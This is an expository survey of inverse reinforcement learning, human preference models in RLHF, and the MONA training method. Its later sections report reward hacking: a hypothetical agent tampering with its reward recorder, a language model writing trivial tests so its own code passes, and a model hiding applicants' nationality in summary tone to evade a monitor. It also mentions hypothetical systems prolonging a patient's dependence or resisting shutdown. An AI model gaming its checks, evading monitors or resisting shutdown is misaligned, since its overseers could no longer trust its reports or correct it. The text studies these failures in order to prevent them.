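A two-step planner at S acts the same way whether the prize is 10 or −10, and it has no choices at R1 or R2 that could reveal more. A one-step planner also acts the same way with or without a penalty of 20 for leaving R1. Either change makes the far-sighted agent go left instead of right.

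More choices on the road would reveal only relative values. Suppose the agent may also quit at R2, and the observer places it there and sees that it strongly prefers the prize to quitting. She learns that the prize is worth, say, 10 more than quitting. But the prize could be worth 10 and quitting 0, or the prize −10 and quitting −20. In the second case, R2 is a trap that a far-sighted agent would avoid, and the two-step planner at S cannot see that either.

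Skalse and Abate prove two general results about this problem. Both compare how much weight the observed agent's discount function d gives to particular later steps with how much the discount function that the observer wants to use afterwards gives to them.

Theorem 9 applies to nearly every environment because it requires only one controllable state, meaning a state (other than the end of the task) that the agent can make more or less likely through its actions. If d(1) differs from γ, then for every reward the agent might have, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy for a far-sighted agent with discount factor γ.

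The other reward changes the original at a controllable state that the agent cannot reach from any other controllable state. It adds x to the reward for entering this state and subtracts x/d(1) from every reward for leaving it. From one step before, the observed agent values these changes as a gain of x and a loss of d(1) × x/d(1) = x, so its choice does not change. From further back, its actions do not affect the chance of reaching the state later, so the change affects all of them equally. A far-sighted agent values the changes as a gain of x and a loss of γx/d(1), which do not cancel, so a large enough x, positive or negative, changes its choice.

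For bounded planning with n of at least 1, d(1) is 1, so the theorem applies whenever γ is below 1. It applies even if the planner sees to the end of the task, because the planner still doesn't discount. At the fork, an undiscounted three-step planner goes right because 10 is more than 1. If entering R1 adds a reward of −100 and leaving it adds 100, the planner's total on the right is still 10. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.9 gets a total of −100 + 90 + 8.1 = −1.9 on the right, so it goes left.

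With n = 0, the agent counts only the next reward and d(1) is 0, so the printed construction would divide by zero. Instead, one can simply change all the rewards for leaving the controllable state by any amount, as when leaving R1 has a reward of −20. The observed agent does not count these rewards when it is one step before that state.

Theorem 9 does not apply to a planner with horizon h ≥ 2 that discounts by the same γ within its horizon, because its d(1) equals γ. For some tasks, its behaviour leaves no more ambiguity about the reward function than a far-sighted agent's does. For example, if no task lasts longer than h steps, the two agents are identical.

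Theorem 8 applies to this planner too, because it covers any two discount functions that differ within the longest possible task. However, it guarantees only that some environment causes the problem. Skalse and Abate construct one in which the agent either stops at once or takes a long road with no further choices. Adding x to the reward for stopping and x/d(t) to the reward t steps down the road does not affect how the observed agent compares the two options, but it does affect the comparison for an agent that gives step t a different weight. If step t lies beyond the observed agent's horizon, d(t) is 0, and changing only the reward at that step is enough. The fork is such an environment for the two-step planner, because the prize lies beyond its horizon.

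Both theorems allow the reward to be any function of the state, action and next state. An observer who already knows some of the rewards may be able to narrow down the reward function further. For instance, if she knew that nothing on the road is harmful, she would know that the prize is not −10.

### A wrong guess about the horizon

So far the observer has known how far ahead the agent looks. If she is wrong about the agent's horizon, she may draw a false conclusion when she would otherwise have drawn none. Suppose she sees the two-step planner go left, and knows every reward at the fork except the prize. If she knows that the planner's horizon is 2, she learns nothing about the prize, but if she thinks the horizon is 3 or more, she concludes that the prize is worth less than about 1.23.

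Skalse and Abate leave errors about general discount functions to future work, but the equivalent long-horizon reward R_h gives part of the answer for a receding-horizon planner. An observer who mistakes a noisy h-step planner for a far-sighted Boltzmann-rational agent infers R_h, up to the changes she can never detect. At the fork with h = 2, she might report the aversion to R1 from the worked example. The planner's real reward doesn't fit its behaviour under her model, so more data makes her more certain of a wrong answer.

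*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, for far-sighted agents, any error in the assumed discount factor γ can lead an observer to infer a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. This holds if potential-based shaping does not change the behaviour the observer's model predicts, as is the case for the standard models, and if the agent's actions affect what happens next. The result does not settle whether a small error in γ leads only to a small error in the reward.

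In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error with a distance between rewards called STARC. To standardise a reward, they consider all the rewards that differ from it by potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between two standardised rewards. It is 0 if both rewards rank all policies the same way, and never more than 1. By contrast, the ordinary distance between the original rewards can be tiny even when they rank policies in opposite ways.

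Skalse proves that, by this measure, even the smallest error in the discount factor rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward lies within 0.5 of the true one. He finds this surprising, since researchers usually choose discount factors rather arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell which one produced a policy. An error in the Boltzmann constant β is harmless by comparison, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number.

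A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an observer to infer a reward that would change the agent's choice. Suppose a far-sighted agent with γ = 0.9 faces a version of the fork where entering R1 gives a reward of −900 and leaving it gives 1,000. These cancel after discounting, so the agent still values going right at 8.1 and going left at 1. The observer knows every reward except the one for leaving R1. She correctly measures the agent's preference for going right as 7.1 but assumes that γ is 0.91. She therefore infers a reward of about 989 for leaving R1, which is about 1% too low. An agent with this reward and the true discount factor would value going right at about −2, so it would go left.

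The example depends on two large rewards that nearly cancel. In the original fork, with the prize as the only unknown, the same mistake would lead the observer to infer a prize of 9.8 instead of 10. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible rewards, so a small error in γ can be harmless, but the observer needs a reason other than its size to believe that hers is.

### Learning the horizon from several agents

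The observer cannot learn the horizon from the behaviour of a single noisy agent if the reward is unrestricted. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any horizon h, the backward construction used for naive shaping produces a reward for which an h-step planner follows π. The construction sets Q^h(s, a) to (1/β) log π(a | s) and works back from the end of the task. Every horizon therefore fits the behaviour perfectly. Cross-validation, which Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu used to choose a discount factor, may find the horizon that predicts best from limited data, but this need not be the one the expert uses.

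Watching several agents with the same reward gives the observer more information about that reward. Suppose two owners of the machine that is either worn or sound have the original rewards and γ = ½, and choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The observer knows that one owner has a horizon of 1 and the other a horizon of 2. The table gives each owner's log-odds of servicing against running.

| State | h = 1 | h = 2 |
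|---|---|---|
| worn | −1 | 1.5 |
| sound | −6 | −3.5 |

The one-step owner's log-odds of servicing equal the immediate reward for servicing minus that for running. Servicing earns 1 less than running when the machine is worn and 6 less when it is sound. The two-step owner's log-odds are 2.5 higher in both states. This increase is half the difference between the best immediate reward in the sound state and the best in the worn state, so that difference is 5. The observer now knows all four rewards up to the same constant added to each. She could not have learned from either owner alone whether a sound machine is better than a worn one. Cao and colleagues showed that observing two far-sighted experts with different discount factors helps in the same way.

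This calculation requires the observer to know both horizons. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the case where she does not. They use "planning horizon" to mean a discount factor, so their experts all take the whole future into account. The experts share a reward that depends only on the state, and each has an unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues give the example of doctors who all want their patients to recover but differ in how quickly they take them off a ventilator.

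For entropy-regularised experts, each guess at the discount factors gives a set of linear equations. The unknowns are the reward of each state and each expert's value for each state. With K experts, |S| states and |A| actions, there are K|A||S| equations and (K + 1)|S| unknowns. A wrong guess may give equations with no solution, in which case the observer can rule it out. But it may also give a reward that is unique up to a constant and reproduces every expert's behaviour, yet is not the true reward. Each further expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong guesses become easier to exclude.

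Yao and colleagues tried discount factors in steps of 0.01 on three small tasks, checking whether any reward function could fit the experts' behaviour. With three experts, a reward fit only at the true discount factors. With two experts on the simplest task, a reward fit at every pair of discount factors they tried, and about 40% of the resulting rewards performed badly on new tasks.

They also developed two practical algorithms, one for optimal experts and one for entropy-regularised ones. On the simplest task, the first found discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These values were wrong but in the right order, so the observer could still tell which expert cared most about the long term. The rewards it learned transferred well to similar tasks. The second algorithm did as well on two of the three tasks but learned one state's reward incorrectly on the other. It accepts solutions that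 match the experts only approximately, so it allows more wrong answers than the equations would. These results also depend on the experts having the same goal, and if they don't, the observer will mistake a difference in goals for a difference in patience.

### What economists add to the data

Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate people's preferences from a series of choices. In their standard model, a person receives a private random bonus for each option, and for one common distribution of these bonuses, the model is mathematically equivalent to an entropy-regularised agent. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an analyst has to fix the distribution of the bonuses, the discount factor and the payoffs of one reference option in every state before the choices determine the remaining payoffs.

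A reference option also removes the ambiguity for a short-sighted planner with a known horizon. Suppose the two-step planner can quit at any point on the right-hand road, and the observer assumes that quitting earns 0. The planner's choices at R2 now reveal what the prize is worth, because a potential that changed the prize would also have to change the reward for quitting. This rules out the trap, where the prize was worth −10 and quitting −20. The result depends on the assumed reward for quitting, which no behaviour could have confirmed.

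To learn the discount factor, economists look for something that affects a person's future but not their immediate payoffs. The failed service in the workshop is an example. It made the far-sighted owner service a worn machine much less often, but it would not have changed the behaviour of an owner with h = 1.

Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that each restriction of this kind gives an equation with the discount factor γ as its only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions but can have more than one. In a simplified case with known payoffs, suppose an option brings a payoff of 1 at the next step and −1 at the step after, and the person's choices show that these add 0.21 to the option's value. Then γ − γ² = 0.21, so γ could be 0.3 or 0.7. Both values fit because a more patient person gives more weight to the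 gain and also to the loss that follows it, so the net effect can be the same.

The horizon of a receding-horizon planner may be easier to measure, because the weight on later rewards drops to zero instead of fading. An observer who can vary a prize and move it further away will see the planner stop responding to changes in the prize once it is beyond the horizon. At the fork, no change to the prize affects what the two-step planner does at S, but changes do affect its behaviour if the choice is one step closer to the prize. The observer must be able to intervene, and must know that the intervention affects nothing else the agent cares about.

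### Inferring the planner and the reward together

The horizon is only one part of how an agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models the whole process as a planner, which may be any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy and wants to recover both the planner and the reward.

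Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. A perfectly rational planner fits any behaviour if the reward function rewards the agent for whatever it does. A planner that minimises reward fits equally well with the sign of that function reversed, as does a planner that follows the observed policy regardless of reward, with a reward of zero. The behaviour at the fork also fits less extreme pairs, such as a two-step planner with a prize of 10 or a far-sighted planner with a prize of 1.

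Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do, does not help here, because the three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. A realistic account of a person's biases and wishes is likely to be more complicated. To prefer it, the observer needs assumptions about how people plan or what they value that do not come from observing their behaviour. Skalse reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

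### When short-sightedness helps the observer

If the observer knows the agent's bias, that bias can help the observer infer the agent's reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan argue this in *Human irrationality* (2021), which developed a 2019 paper, *Irrationality can help reward inference*. They simulated agents with various biases, including hyperbolic discounting, by altering the Bellman equation, and compared what an observer could infer from each.

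An observer who treated a systematically biased agent as a rational one with random noise inferred its rewards much less accurately than one who modelled the bias correctly. Sometimes she would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her initial beliefs. But an observer who modelled the bias correctly could learn more about rewards from some biased agents than from a perfectly rational one.

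In the workshop, suppose the observer knows that running the machine earns 1 when it is worn and 6 when it is sound, but not whether servicing earns 0 or 2. A far-sighted optimal owner with γ = ½ alternates between servicing and running in both cases, so his behaviour does not help her tell them apart. An owner with h = 1 runs the worn machine if servicing earns 0 and services it if servicing earns 2. If she knows that he looks only one step ahead, a single choice with a worn machine shows her whether servicing is rewarding in itself or only through the income that follows.

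The far-sighted owner's choices can also reveal more than the one-step owner's. Suppose she knows that servicing earns 0 but not whether running a sound machine earns 6 or 2. The far-sighted owner services the worn machine if the reward is 6 and runs it if the reward is 2, while the one-step owner runs it either way. Rewards beyond its horizon do not affect a short-sighted agent's choices, so those choices reveal its immediate rewards more directly but reveal nothing about the later ones.

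## Human preference judgements that mix reward with expected future value

An observer can also show people two short recordings of behaviour, called segments, and ask which they prefer. A learning algorithm then looks for a reward function that explains their answers. This is the usual first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train game-playing agents and language models. Like IRL, it needs a behavioural model, but of the person judging the segments rather than the agent. Because a segment ends after a few steps, the learner has to assume whether the judge also considers what would happen afterwards.

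### What a judge might be scoring

The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that they do. Each segment's score is the sum of its rewards, called the partial return, and the chance that the judge prefers segment 1 is

1/(1 + exp(score 2 − score 1))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The learner picks the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely.

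Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where judging recordings by partial return seems wrong. In one recording, a car is speeding towards a brick wall when the recording ends. In the other, a car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second car's reward and the first car's crash is not recorded. They propose that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's estimate of the value of the last state to the partial return.

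At the fork, where γ is 0.9 and the prize of 10 lies at the end of the right-hand road, the scores for a single step are:

| Score | How to compute it | Left (S to L) | Right (S to R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| partial return | sum of rewards | 1 | 0 |
| bootstrapped return | sum of rewards plus value of the last state | 1 | 8.1 |
| negative regret | sum of advantages | −7.1 | 0 |

A judge who uses the partial return resembles a planner with no terminal value, and one who uses the bootstrapped return resembles a planner that has one. If outcomes are deterministic and the judge's values are correct, the bootstrapped return and the sum of advantages over a segment differ only by the value of the starting state, so they predict the same choice between segments that start in the same state.

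### What people weigh in practice

To test the first and last of these scores, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost 1 or 2 per step, depending on the road surface. Participants played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could compute both scores for every segment.

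The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer) was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for a typical answer. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This test combines the values of the first and last states, so it doesn't show how much the first state matters by itself.

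Both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving when they had plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The test favoured the partial-return model, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial-return model's policy did worse than one that acted at random.

These participants had just studied the rewards and the map, and people with less training may judge differently. Designers can also influence how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned to add the score so far to the best score still available, and were then asked which path had the "highest biggest possible final score". *SP3O* (2026) instead proposes a preference model between partial return and regret, in which people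 weigh the value of the last state and action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories rather than short segments. If two trajectories start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task, partial return and regret predict the same preference because there is no future reward left to estimate.

### How the judge's forecast gets into the reward

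Suppose a judge scores a single step by R(s, a, s') + γV(s'), and the learner believes that only the reward counts. If both segments in every pair start in the same state, the rewards that fit are

R̂(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γV(s') + c(s)

where c can be any function of the starting state, because it adds the same amount to both segments. With c(s) = −V(s), the extra terms are a potential-based shaping reward with V as the potential. With c = 0, the agent collects the value of a state each time it enters and never pays anything back on leaving.

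The difference matters if the agent can return to states it has already visited. The table is for the version of the fork with a road from R1 back to S, and for a judge who knows V*.

| Step | Intended reward | Learned, c = 0 | Learned, c(s) = −V*(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to L | 1 | 1 | −7.1 |
| S to R1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| R1 to R2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| R1 back to S | 0 | 7.29 | −1.71 |
| R2 to the end | 10 | 10 | 0 |

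Both learned rewards explain the judge's answers perfectly. With the reward in the last column, a far-sighted agent goes straight to the prize. With c = 0, going straight there is worth 24.3, but walking back and forth between S and R1 forever is worth about 77, so the agent never collects the prize, like the bicycle that rode in circles. An agent that counts only the next reward goes to the prize with either column, because the right step has the highest reward in every state.

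Comparisons between segments with different starting states determine c, up to a constant. From these comparisons, the learner infers c = 0 if judges use the bootstrapped return and c = −V* if they use regret. The learned reward can therefore be harmful under one account of human judgement and harmless under the other, even though the two accounts agree on every pair of segments that start in the same state.

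Longer segments help when all pairs share a starting state. Over two or more steps, the learned rewards must add up to the true rewards plus the value of the last state only. Subtracting V(s), the value of the state each step leaves, makes the values in between cancel. No other correction does this, apart from adding a constant and special cases like the chessboard maze. The learner can find this solution only if its reward function can depend on both ends of a step, because a function of a single state can't subtract the value of the state being left and add the value of the state being entered.

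### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards of this restricted kind. They call a reward function conflated if, up to scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × the intended reward + β × V*

for some β above 0. V* measures how good a state is as a means, and β is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states. An agent usually spends a long time in a common state, where its reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the "instrumental goal", where its reward is −1. From there it can stay, receiving −1 per step, or move to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. The best policy is always to move on, and the worst is to stay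 at the instrumental goal, for an average of −1.

The paper's illustration uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The value of the common state is set to zero because only differences in value matter.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| V* | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| mixture with β = 0.15 | 0 | 1.7 | 19.8 |

Under the mixture, an agent that always moves on averages about 1.3 per step, because it spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal gives 1.7 per step, so the agent stays, and its average intended reward is −1 instead of the 1.1 it would get by moving on. In this case, any β above about 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay.

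Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent does as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε small enough. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² suffice. For β = 0.1 this means M above 900, but these conditions are stricter than necessary. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a mixing weight β of just over 0.002 already keeps the agent at the instrumental goal. Such a small weight is enough because V* at that state is close to 1,000, so 0.2% of it raises the reward there from −1 to about 1.

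They also show how human choices could produce such a reward. Judges compare single steps from the same starting state and weigh the value of the state each step reaches. The learner fits a state-only reward under the partial-return model. With unlimited data and enough pairs to connect all the states, the learned reward is exactly V* plus a constant. In the three-state example, with ε = 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds about 1.08. With longer segments, the learner instead recovers a mixture of reward and value.

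A proper shaping term would do no harm here. Adding V*(s') − V*(s) to the intended reward changes nothing when the agent stays put, so the reward for staying would still be −1. Marklund and colleagues tested the hope that rewarding means merely guides the agent towards ends. Their example shows that this hope can fail badly when V*(s) is not subtracted.

Their proof covers only this example, but they name two features that probably make other environments vulnerable:

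- The agent cannot often return to the states with high reward.
- It can often visit some states that have high value but a reward well below average.

The first Atari game they discuss, *Montezuma's Revenge*, has both. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play it using rewards learned from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The trained agent instead stayed at the top of the ladder, and a video shows that the learned reward was high there. This fits the explanation well, but it is only one case. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be a neat mixture of R and V*.

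They also give two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is good. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the most rewarding policy could be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never move on to longer ones. In the second, a system that people want to shut down might collect reward for steps towards shutdown, and would then have a reason to stay on.

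### When the learner recovers an advantage

If people judge by regret, the learner recovers an advantage function instead of V*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine this case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, as the one-step shaped rewards did at the fork. The best action in every state earns zero, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

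In a 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on partial return may not. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or a fair gamble between losing 10 and winning some amount. A noiseless judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above 0 and 0 above losing, whether the win is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is 11, so a judge who compares decisions reveals which amount it is. However, Knox and colleagues count a reward as identified if it has the same optimal policies in the task at hand, which is a weaker standard than finding the intended reward. Potential-based shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so a regret-based judge gives the same answers with the original reward as with any shaped version. A noisy judge who added up only the rewards would reveal the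 difference, because shaping changes a segment's partial return according to where it starts and ends.

A learned advantage is never exact. Adding a constant to every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so these comparisons cannot determine the constant. In an undiscounted version of the fork, walking from S to R1 and back has a total advantage of zero, because the prize is still there afterwards. If the learner overestimates every advantage by 0.1, each lap earns 0.2 and the agent never finishes. If it underestimates them, the agent has a reason to end the task by any route.

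In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned advantage against one that treated the advantages as rewards and maximised their sum. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the highest total learned reward around any loop predicted which agent would do better. Adding recordings of steps after a task has ended, which all earn zero reward, pushed the best advantage in each state closer to zero and reduced the problem of treating advantages as rewards. In a separate test on 100 tasks, Q-learning learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true rewards.

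They conclude that the mistake does surprisingly little harm on average, which may explain why the partial-return model works as well as it does. They still advise choosing the action with the highest advantage directly, because summing advantages takes more training and can introduce an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing. All the preferences in these tests came from a simulated judge that followed the regret model, so the results don't show whether the same holds for human judgements.

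### Wrong forecasts, other discount factors and changed worlds

Real judges don't know V*, but their wrong forecasts can be harmless if they score outcomes rather than decisions. Suppose the judge of the machine (γ = ½) believes that servicing never repairs a worn machine. He then values a worn machine at 2 and a sound one at 7. If he sees a recording in which a service succeeds and scores the outcome, he gives it 0 + ½ × 7 = 3.5, against 2 for running the worn machine. A learner that also subtracts his value for the starting state has added a potential-based term to the reward. His values are wrong, but the 1999 theorem holds for any bounded potential, so the optimal policy doesn't change. If he instead scores the decision to service, he relies on his belief that it won't repair the machine and gives it 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Servicing then has an advantage of −1 and running has 0, so an agent with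 these rewards never services the machine.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the second kind of error with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge may prefer a move to the left. A learner that knows the real map and assumes correct advantages will infer that the person likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting a reward and a value function together, so that the value function can account for the mistaken belief. Under two assumptions, they prove that the reward then ranks possible futures as the person does. One is that the person ranks segments by the futures he imagines after them. The proof also uses comparisons between segments that start in different places, because if all pairs shared a start, a potential could move from the value function into the reward without changing any predicted preference.

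The judge's discount factor has to match the agent's as well. A judge who doesn't discount sees no loss in walking back from R1 to S, since the prize of 10 is still available. The learned advantage is therefore zero for that step and for every step on the way to the prize. An agent that discounts by 0.9 and maximises these advantages has no preference between collecting the prize and walking back and forth for ever, although under the intended reward each delay lowers its discounted return.

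A change in the world can also make the learned reward misleading, as it did for the rewards fitted to short-horizon planners. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, considers a grid where a step towards the goal earns 0 and any other step earns −1. If the goal moved, the agent would keep walking to the goal's old location. A learner that has stored R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s) instead of one advantage for each action can adapt to some changes, as the learner with h = 1 did when servicing stopped working.

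### Reward models for language models

For language models, a judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt, and the learner fits a reward model that scores responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this model, which scores a whole answer, from a value function, which estimates the reward still to come after part of an answer. In a conversation, the reward model's score can also include expected future value, because a judge may prefer a response that asks a clarifying question for the better answer it will lead to.

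Knox and colleagues argue that this can be a good thing. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 treated each response as a separate one-step task, which amounts to setting γ to 0 even though the conversation may go on for many turns. The training code is the same whether the scores are interpreted as rewards or as advantages. If they were ordinary rewards, this approach would ignore everything after the response, but if they are advantages, they already take later turns into account, and choosing the response with the highest score is correct.

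On this view, a reward that mixes in value suffices in the setting where people supplied the comparisons. The unknown c(s) doesn't matter there, because all responses to a prompt have the same starting state. Training usually chooses the response one token at a time, but the model gets the score only after the last token, so it cannot collect the same value repeatedly. The argument requires the judges' forecasts to be good. It also fails if the scores are added up over several turns, for example to train a model on the long-term results of its conversations. Knox remarks in his slides that the "reward function" in RLHF is not one in the usual sense.

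The same difficulty arises within a single answer when developers score individual reasoning steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that many automatic systems label a step by completing the solution from there several times and counting how often the result is correct. This label estimates value, even if the developer uses it as a reward, because it depends on what comes next. Suppose a partial solution has an 80% chance of success. If training added up the labels, ten further steps that left this chance unchanged would earn 8, while finishing correctly at once would earn 1. Rewarding the change in the label between steps would give those ten steps zero reward.

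Kim, Cho and colleagues also derive which rewards fit a given language model when training penalises it for moving away from a reference model. These rewards include a potential-based term, as in Cao and colleagues' result for entropy-regularised agents, here with an arbitrary function of the text so far. The function cancels when whole answers are compared as single actions, but it affects the estimated value of intermediate steps in step-by-step training. Their method, RePO, therefore models preferences as regret, comparing the best continuation with the one expected from the policy that wrote the text. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. These gains are evidence that the regret model is useful for training, but they don't establish that it correctly describes how people judge.

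## Training a system one step at a time on far-sighted approval

When people judge recordings of behaviour, their forecasts can unintentionally enter the learned reward. A designer can also put forecasts there on purpose. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed such a training method. The agent is trained to maximise only its next reward, and an overseer (a person or a system that supervises it) adds to that reward a judgement of how useful each action will be later.

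The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want if she understood it, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Some hacks take a single action, such as a chatbot telling a user what he wants to hear. Others take several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. A designer who notices a hack can change the reward, so Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with multi-step hacks that nobody notices.

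### What the learner optimises

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the rewards of all later steps. MONA replaces them with the overseer's approval A(s, a), so the agent maximises

R(s, a, s') + A(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action leads to. The method cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the agent as if every step were a complete task. A later reward therefore cannot reinforce the actions that led to it.

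Suppose the fork has a third road, which leads to a control room. Walking there earns nothing, but once inside, the agent can tamper with the device that records its reward, which then shows 100 and ends the task. The overseer knows about the prize of 10 on the right-hand road. He doesn't know that the device is vulnerable and sees no use in visiting the control room. With γ = 0.9, the learner's scores for the three roads are:

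| What the learner counts | Left | Right | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| all recorded rewards | 1 | 8.1 | 90 |
| next reward only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| next reward plus the overseer's approval | 1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| next reward plus approval based on observed outcomes | 1 | 8.1 | 90 |

The ordinary learner goes to the control room and the MONA learner goes right. The overseer did not have to recognise tampering for this to happen, as long as he had no reason to recommend the route that leads to it.

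Farquhar and colleagues generalize this point with a diagram whose arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity in its training objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they run only through the next state and the current step's reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, but it gains nothing by arranging high rewards or approval for later steps.

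A MONA learner is a one-step planner, so the results for h = 1 apply. If reward and approval together equal the advantage for the intended reward, the learner acts optimally, as the one-step planner did at the fork. Approval can also help when it falls short of this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the discounted value of the next state under some expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as that expert from every state. Suppose the expert always runs the machine, worn or sound, and γ = ½. Under this policy a worn machine is worth 2 and a sound one 7. The learner then scores servicing a worn machine at 0 + ½ × 7 = 3.5 and running it at 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. It therefore services the machine and earns a discounted return of 4 from the worn state, compared with the expert's 2.

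But nothing later corrects the overseer's mistakes. If he believes that the dead end on the left is worth 20, the learner scores going left at 19 and going right at 8.1, so it goes left. The same number did no harm as a potential for a far-sighted agent because later deductions cancelled it, but the MONA learner doesn't count those deductions.

Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never hack. If it wandered into the control room by chance, the 100 would be its next reward, and it would tamper unless the overseer strongly disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that stumbling on the first half of a hack is much less dangerous than searching for it.

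### Two tasks for a language model

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned to do in the first.

In one task the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The task imitates a situation in which people rely on an AI system to help evaluate its own work. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement.

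After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. It earned a higher recorded reward than the MONA learner but did much worse on tests it had not written. The MONA learner improved steadily on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They also report that without the bad-programmer prompt, the ordinary learner still learned to cheat, while the MONA learner had nothing new to learn.

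The other task was to review invented loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application, then used only that summary to decide whether to accept or reject it. In the data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. Each decision earned 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

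The ordinary learner scored above 0.4, although its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its summary for a Welsh woman who earned slightly more than she spent reported a very low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for an English woman with identical finances warned that she had very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply, but the MONA learner's stayed at about 0.4. They ran each method five times.

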